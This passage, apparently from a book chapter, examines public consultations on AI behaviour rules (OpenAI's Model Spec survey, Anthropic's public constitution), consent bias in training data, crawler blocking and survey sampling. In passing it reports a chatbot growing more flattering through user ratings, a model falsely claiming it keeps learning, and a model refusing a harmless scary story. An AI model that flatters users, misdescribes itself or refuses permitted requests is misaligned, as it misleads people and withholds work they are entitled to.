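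The larger exercise concerned the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person saw five to 20 invented requests on contested subjects, with four answers to each, but did not read the Model Spec. Models wrote the answers, most of which were meant to represent different opinions about the best way to reply. Participants ranked the four answers, explained their ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer.

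OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This figure is weaker support for OpenAI's rules than it appears. The Model Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation, so another model might have ranked the answers differently. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 Thinking on human preference data before giving it the rules, so some of the agreement may come from that training. OpenAI acknowledges both problems. It could test the effect of the earlier training by having the model rank the answers again without the Model Spec. If the model still agreed with people about 80% of the time, the figure would be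 little evidence about the rules.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the rules, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read the answers of a million people.

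### What OpenAI accepted and refused

The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, lists the main outcomes:

| Subject | What participants favoured | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Allowing it | Clarified that the rules permit it, whatever the topic |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Allowing more of it | Refused, because it could enable political targeting on a large scale |
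| Erotica for consenting adults | Allowing it | Deferred it for more research and product work |

OpenAI distinguishes clarifications, which make the wording fit a principle it already holds, from changes to the principles themselves. The change it adopted on political content was a clarification. OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept public proposals that affect its most authoritative rules.

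OpenAI had good reasons for refusing tailored political content. A participant may see nothing wrong with one persuasive letter to one voter, and the danger appears only when somebody sends ten million different letters. The survey showed people single answers, so it couldn't measure what they would think about effects on that scale. But OpenAI could have explained the risk to the participants and asked them again. It did not show them the final proposals, and it concedes that it may have misread what they meant.

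The decision on erotica didn't last long. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reports that by mid-October OpenAI had said it would allow erotic content for adults, and its chief executive was defending the change against critics. The company may have been following its survey, responding to customer demand, or both. Outsiders can't tell, which is a problem for any consultation whose organiser also makes the final decision.

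### Later exercises

In January 2026 OpenAI released the criteria that its participants had written and rated. The full collection covers 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria, many of which conflict (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). A shorter version keeps, for each request, up to four highly rated criteria that are meant to be compatible.

To test the criteria, 982 people, including 297 new participants, ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores under the criteria, an individual participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the participants' combined ranking on about three in four pairs. The criteria therefore predict a group's preferences better than an individual's.

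Combining the criteria involves another unadvertised voting rule. Participants did not see what others had written, so each new criterion was rated only by its writer. The full version multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. So a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 out of 10 counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average.

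The shorter version can also contradict itself. In one request, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The criteria require the chatbot to stay neutral and express no personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria express participants' views, not OpenAI's, and that a higher score isn't always better. OpenAI can use the criteria to see where its models differ from participants' views without promising to change the models to match.

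Other researchers have worked on the answers that people choose between. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* presents a dataset, hosted under Facebook's name, of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. Its researchers found that a model's usual answers to a question are too similar to reveal the main ways in which people's values differ. For example, if every answer is a polite refusal, people can't show that they wanted something else. The researchers therefore prompted the model to give deliberately varied answers.

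### Does public input govern any model?

Neither company appears to have released a model whose rules the public decided. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project said it hoped developers would build such processes into their main models. Anthropic took one step in that direction with Claude 3, whose model card, released in March 2024, credits the exercise with a new principle on respect for disability rights. The exercise thus affected a product that many people used, but Anthropic chose which principle to take from it.

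The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes a broader commitment, that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company makes changes in practice. Anyone who works there can propose one. The company considers public feedback, among other things, but the public has no vote on the final text, which a group of people from different departments approves.

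Even a rule the public had written would not fully control a model. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and says its released models don't yet fully meet it. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against their developers' published rules, found that GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average, and less often with the rule against political manipulation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 84%. These models are old now, and OpenAI reports broad improvement since. But if participants get a rule changed, someone still needs to check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

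Users also influence models without being consulted. *SpecEval* notes that OpenAI traced an increase in flattery partly to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Those users were rating single answers, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted a more flattering chatbot. Millions of these quick ratings may affect a model more than a carefully considered survey of 1,000 people.

### A fair procedure

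The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that developers should look for principles that are widely held to be fair, rather than try to discover the true morality and program it into machines. His reason was that people will go on disagreeing about morality. Developers can find fair principles through a procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. People may then accept the result even if they would have chosen differently, as the losing side in an election usually does.

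Huang and colleagues present their method as one possible procedure of this kind, because every participant could propose statements and vote on equal terms. The voting was equal, but the procedure also included deciding what to ask, whom to invite, which statements to remove and what to do with the result, and Anthropic and its partner had sole control over those decisions. Whether the method passes Gabriel's test therefore depends on whether their advantage was arbitrary.

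There is a case for giving a developer a strong voice on safety, because it knows what its model can do, is responsible for the harm the model causes, and may see dangers that a participant with five minutes per question would miss. This doesn't justify letting the developer decide alone on matters in which it has a commercial interest, such as how much flattery or erotica to allow. People accept that a supreme court can strike down a popular law partly because the judges don't profit from the outcome. A developer's veto would be easier to defend if it covered only listed dangers and an outside body could review each use.

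### Participation-washing

Critics could accuse the companies of participation-washing, or consultation for show. They could note that OpenAI concluded from its survey that people largely agree with it, that the change it made on political content fitted its existing principles, and that it can ignore the next survey. In 2023 the participants who could rank anything they liked put oversight of AI first. A chatbot can't provide oversight by choosing one answer over another, so an exercise about how a chatbot should behave leaves it out. Huang and colleagues warn that work like theirs could distract from public input into how AI companies are run.

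In the companies' defence, both published data that others can use against them. OpenAI also disclosed that participants had wanted things it refused to do, which a company interested only in publicity would probably have left out. Anthropic was running a first experiment, and it would have been reckless to promise in advance to sell whatever model the vote produced.

Motives are hard to establish, but outsiders can look at what the company committed to beforehand. OpenAI could announce before its next survey that it will adopt every proposal with, say, 75% support unless it publishes a specific safety reason for refusing. It could then show participants the final wording and report how many still support it. The charge is fair if the survey could not have led the company to do anything it didn't already want to do.

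### Popular rules that turn out badly

A fair vote can still produce a bad rule, such as the one in the public's constitution that favours answers suggesting the AI learns from its mistakes. Asked whether it could learn new things, the model trained on this constitution replied "Absolutely!" and claimed that it was designed to keep improving. The other model correctly said that its knowledge did not change between conversations. The public's constitution also calls for honesty, but the pleasant rule about self-improvement seems to have outweighed that here. Similarly, the first model refused a request for a scary story about death.

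The participants probably didn't want either result. They voted on short statements without seeing how a model would apply them, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples in future. Someone who liked "least scary" might change her mind if she learned that it could stop a chatbot from mentioning a dangerous drug reaction. Developers also write rules with unintended effects, so this kind of mistake isn't an argument against public input itself.

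People may understand a rule and still support something wrong, which is a harder problem. Under one of the public's rules, answers should be "as law abiding as possible", which would be a poor guide in a country that bans criticism of the government. Gabriel's argument is a reason to accept such a rule as legitimate for now, even if it is wrong, much as someone can accept an election result and still campaign against the winner. That reason holds only if people can reopen the question, so a single consultation isn't enough.

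### The data underneath

Both exercises concerned models that the companies had already pretrained on collected data. Anthropic's two experimental models had the same pretraining, so changing the constitution did not remove anyone's writing from the data, including Ingrid's 2019 post if it was there.

Rule 30 of the public's constitution reads, "Choose the response that least invades privacy". The model could apply this rule only to the answers it wrote. Participants were asked for rules about a chatbot's behaviour, so they could not vote on how Anthropic should obtain its training text.

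## Whom do consenting and surveyed people represent?

If people can refuse to share their data, developers are left with data from those who agreed or never objected, just as a company that asks people what they want hears only from those who take part. Either group may differ from everyone else, so a developer could ask permission, consult the public and still build a chatbot that suits many people badly. These differences matter little when a model is learning grammar, but a lot when it is learning about an illness or how to treat a frightened patient.

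### What leaves when websites refuse

News sites that block AI crawlers tend to be more reliable than those that don't. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades outlets on accuracy and political leaning. Among the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figures were 23% and 4.6%. Reputable sites are more popular on average, but popularity didn't fully explain the gap.

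In May 2025, 52.5% of reputable news sites blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, compared with 4.8% of misinformation sites. If nine in ten news pages on the web came from reputable sites, and sites that block had as many pages as sites that don't, misinformation would make up 10% of all news pages but 18% of the pages GPTBot may collect.

The real shift may be smaller, because some servers block crawlers regardless of their robots.txt files. When the researchers sent requests under ClaudeBot's name, 25.6% of the misinformation sites and 24.8% of the reputable ones refused them. Developers also filter what they collect, and rich ones can buy licences to content they can't crawl, while a university that can't afford licences has to do without it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington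 Post* and *Le Monde* blocked other AI crawlers but admitted those of OpenAI, with which they had licensing deals.

The sites that stay open are also more partisan. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 58.0% of politically neutral news outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Another of their measures suggests a tilt towards both ends of the political spectrum rather than only the right. They sorted about 15,000 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared links to them on Twitter. Of the sites that both parties shared, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of sites with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one. In September 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, balanced and partisan sites had blocked Common Crawl's crawler at almost the same low rate.

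It is less clear how much this has changed training data. By one of the paper's measures, strongly partisan sites supplied 27.7% of the text in FineWeb in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025. The paper's other figures for this shift conflict with these, and it doesn't claim that blocking caused the change. The share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose slightly. But the model that Fan and colleagues trained without opted-out sites was worse at rejecting false claims, which is consistent with a loss of reliable sources.

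When some reputable news sites block its crawler, a developer can compensate by drawing more heavily on those that remain open. If half of the sites block it, for example, the developer can use each of the others twice. This restores the balance between reliable and unreliable news, but it doesn't recover reporting that only the missing outlets published.

### Patients who say yes

Requiring individual consent also changes who is in the data. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion consent bias and have measured it more carefully than AI developers have.

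*REPRESENT* examined more than 40,000 patients admitted to a Swiss hospital in one year. The hospital sought general consent to research on their records, and 64% did not give it. Those who consented were older, better off, and more likely to be Swiss and to speak the local language. They had cancer and chronic heart disease more often, but dementia and drug problems less often. A medical model trained only on their records would have less data on patients who may already struggle to get good care.

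Requiring consent can exclude a whole group from the data. *The impact of consent on observational research* (Macleod and Watt, 2008) revisits a study of how doctors treated affluent and deprived women with breast cancer. The researchers had first reviewed the women's records without consent, as the rules then allowed, and later sought consent for a questionnaire. None of the women who consented had cancer that was already advanced when they first saw a doctor. Some of the women with advanced cancer may have been too ill to answer by then, or have died.

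Trust also affects who takes part. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) reports that people who trust researchers are more willing to donate records of what they do online, and more likely to complete the donation. Lawenda cites research in which protecting oneself online depended less on skill than on attitudes such as cynicism about privacy. Someone who thinks her data is already lost may not bother to opt out or to volunteer. A patients' organisation that collected conversations from volunteers with epilepsy would probably hear less from people whom doctors had let down.

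The choice between opt-in and opt-out affects the bias because many people never reply. *Ethical issues in implementation research* cites two studies in which researchers asked family doctors' patients for access to their records. In the American study, 67% agreed, 25% refused and 8% did not respond. In the British study, 61% agreed, 7% refused and 32% did not respond. Opt-in excludes people who don't respond, so the British researchers got access to 61% of the records. Under opt-out, they would have had access to 93% if the same patients had not responded.

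The missing people may also be sicker. The same article describes a randomised trial in which 38% of angina patients attended a clinic when they had to opt in and 50% when they had to opt out. The opt-out group was in poorer health.

Opt-out data is often more representative than opt-in data because it includes people who never made a decision, but this also makes it weaker as consent. Researchers can reduce this conflict by following up with people who don't reply, but this is expensive. A Canadian disease register spent a quarter of its budget on seeking consent and still reached only 50.6% participation.

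Checking for consent bias is awkward because it requires information about people who didn't consent. The Swiss hospital could make its comparison because it held everyone's records. A chatbot company that deleted all data about users who refused training could not find out how they differed from other users, but it could keep totals, such as how many people in each age group refused.

### How many people a survey needs

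Even a perfectly random sample can be wrong by chance. If n people answer and a share p of them agree, the true figure will be within this distance of the result in about 95 of 100 such samples:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Anthropic consulted 1,002 Americans, and OpenAI about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. The other 18 countries therefore shared about 667 participants, or 37 each. The margins would be roughly as follows if both had been random samples:

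| Group | People | Margin around a 50% result |
|---|---|---|
| All of Anthropic's participants | 1,002 | 3 points |
| Those with epilepsy (about 1%) | 10 | 31 points |
| OpenAI's American participants | 333 | 5 points |
| Each of OpenAI's other countries, on average | 37 | 16 points |

If six of the ten people with epilepsy wanted a chatbot to refer them to a doctor, the true figure for everyone with epilepsy could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. Reducing the margin of error to five points would take 385 people with the condition, and a general survey would need about 38,500 participants to find them. Researchers could recruit 400 much more cheaply through clinics and patients' organisations, and count them as only 1% of the public in the overall result.

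These margins cover only chance. They don't allow for the possibility that the people who answer differ from those who don't, which survey organisers try to correct in three ways:

- **Random selection** gives everyone a known chance of an invitation, so organisers can't just invite those who are easiest to reach. The people they invite can still decline.
- **Quotas** keep recruitment open until the sample matches the population on chosen traits, such as age and sex. The people who fill each quota are still volunteers.
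- **Weighting** counts some answers more than others after the survey, to correct the balance between groups.

Suppose a fifth of the population is over 65, but only 100 of 1,000 respondents are. Among respondents, 70% of the older people and 40% of the younger people want a chatbot to list warning signs. The unweighted result is 43%. Counting each older person twice, and each younger person slightly less than once, raises it to 46%. But if the survey was online, it missed older people who don't use the internet, perhaps 90% of whom would want the warnings. Weighting can't reveal this, because it only counts the answers of older people who are online more heavily.

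### Screening out the people who matter

Anthropic accepted only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it. Suppose 40% of adults would pass such a screen, and 70% of them support a rule that only 30% of other adults support. The true level of support is 46%, but a screened survey of 1,000 people would put it at about 70%, with a margin of three points. Surveying 100,000 people would give the same estimate with a margin of 0.3 points, making the company more confident in the wrong answer. Weighting couldn't correct the error because the survey includes nobody who failed the screen.

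The screen was meant to keep out junk submissions, and it would do little harm if the company only wanted to know what informed users think. But a chatbot may also affect people who have never taken an interest in AI, for example by advising Ingrid's doctor or assessing her cousin's job application.

Organisers can test attention directly instead. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, researchers sometimes showed workers four answers, only one of which was relevant to the question. If the question asked for a school science essay, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and details of a cruise. They removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests. This excludes careless people without excluding those who know little about AI.

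Requiring participants to read English causes the same problem as requiring familiarity with AI. English speakers in Brazil or India are likely to be better educated than their neighbours, so a survey of them may make countries look more alike than they are. Translating the survey would change that, but recruiting more English speakers wouldn't.

### What two large studies found

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants received £9 an hour to describe what they wanted from a chatbot, then talk to several of 21 language models and rate the answers. The British and American samples matched census figures for age, sex and ethnicity. The dataset as a whole was less balanced, with 65% of participants white and 59% holding a university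 degree. Everyone needed English for the task, and 59% were native speakers. Of the 50 participants from the Middle East, 94% were from Israel.

Participants' backgrounds affected what they asked about. Americans, for instance, raised abortion more often than people from any other region. Region also seemed to affect which models people liked. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. But the study had only 60 participants from Asia and 118 from Africa, and Kirk and colleagues showed that samples of 100 people produce very noisy rankings, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

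The researchers also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. When only men chose, other people tended to be less satisfied. Choices by 100 white Americans were slightly better for the population as a whole than choices by a representative sample of 100 Americans, but worse for people who weren't white. Even a perfectly representative sample would have left most people preferring another model, because the most popular model had no more than a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among the four or fewer on offer.

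The newer study has two parts with very different samples. For its survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States), matching national figures for age, sex, education and region. Participants read, mostly in their own language, everyday requests such as one for help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers. Three of the answers expressed different values, for example by stressing religion and family or individual choice.

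People's preferences varied much more within each of the five countries than between them. With 3,000 people in each country, large national differences would have shown up. The researchers suspect none appeared because the requests were everyday ones, since older surveys that asked about God or abortion did find such differences. A company that wants to know how a chatbot should write a wedding toast may therefore learn more by consulting a wide range of people in one country than by adding countries. If nationality is a poor predictor of what someone wants, quotas based on nationality also do little to make a sample representative of people's preferences.

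For the second part, a dataset called Community Alignment, the researchers hired 3,603 workers in the same countries through a data-labelling firm. They wanted the sample to match each country's users of generative AI in age, sex, education and ethnicity, but it did not. In India 69% of the workers were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Half of the French workers had done at least some postgraduate study, and fewer than 7% had left education after secondary school or earlier. The instructions were in English, which probably made the imbalance worse. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected 2,215 workers who were roughly balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, but they could not balance education.

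### Models as stand-ins for people

A company might avoid these difficulties by asking a language model to answer as a 70-year-old farmer or a woman with epilepsy, which costs almost nothing and requires no one's consent.

Models tend to give a narrower range of answers than people do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compared its survey with answers from 21 models. The models' English answers almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and covered the leanings of only 41% of participants. That figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because it excludes all cases where someone chose a standard answer from the model Llama, as Americans did 61% of the time. The models are also older, and the test had them answer users, not impersonate survey respondents. But the paper cites Wang and colleagues (2025), who warn that models used in place of human participants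 can misrepresent identity groups and flatten the differences within them.

Models can produce other views on request, but the instructions determine how often each view appears. Four ordinary answers from a model included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked for four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. A survey is meant to measure how common each view is, and a model can't provide that measurement if the result depends on the wording of the prompt. Some models also expressed more traditional values in Hindi than in English, so a simulated Indian respondent's opinions could depend on the language of the question.

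Kirk and colleagues found a smaller example when they used GPT-4 Turbo to sort participants' descriptions of their ethnicity. The model classified people who had written "american" as white. Two of the researchers then checked the labels by hand.

Simulated respondents are most accurate when the model knows a lot about a particular person. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, a model predicted people's survey answers better from two-hour interviews with them than from facts such as age, race and party alone. The more accurate simulation therefore required interviewing the real person first. Simulated respondents may be useful for testing whether a question is confusing, but a company that wants to rely on their answers has to compare them with real people's answers for each group. It therefore still has to recruit people from the groups that are hardest to reach.

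### Compared with the crawl

Critics of surveys should compare them with what developers use now, which is also skewed. Most people in the world don't speak English, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 50.5% of the million most visited websites are mainly in English, 6.2% in Japanese and 6.0% in Spanish, and that Common Crawl has a broadly similar mix. PRISM is even more skewed towards English, with 99% of its text in the language, but 66% of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in other languages.

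Paid ratings, which shape a chatbot's behaviour more directly, have sometimes come from very few people. In a well-known dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, 28 workers, all in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the judgements. Even a mediocre survey of 1,000 people covers a wider range of people.

One clear advantage of a crawl is that it can include many people from small groups. Anthropic's consultation probably reached about ten people with epilepsy, while the archive of Ingrid's forum may contain posts by thousands. But the posts don't show what their writers want from a chatbot, and a developer usually can't tell how old the writers are, where they live or who is missing. By contrast, Community Alignment could count the men among its Indian workers, see that there were too many, and recruit again.
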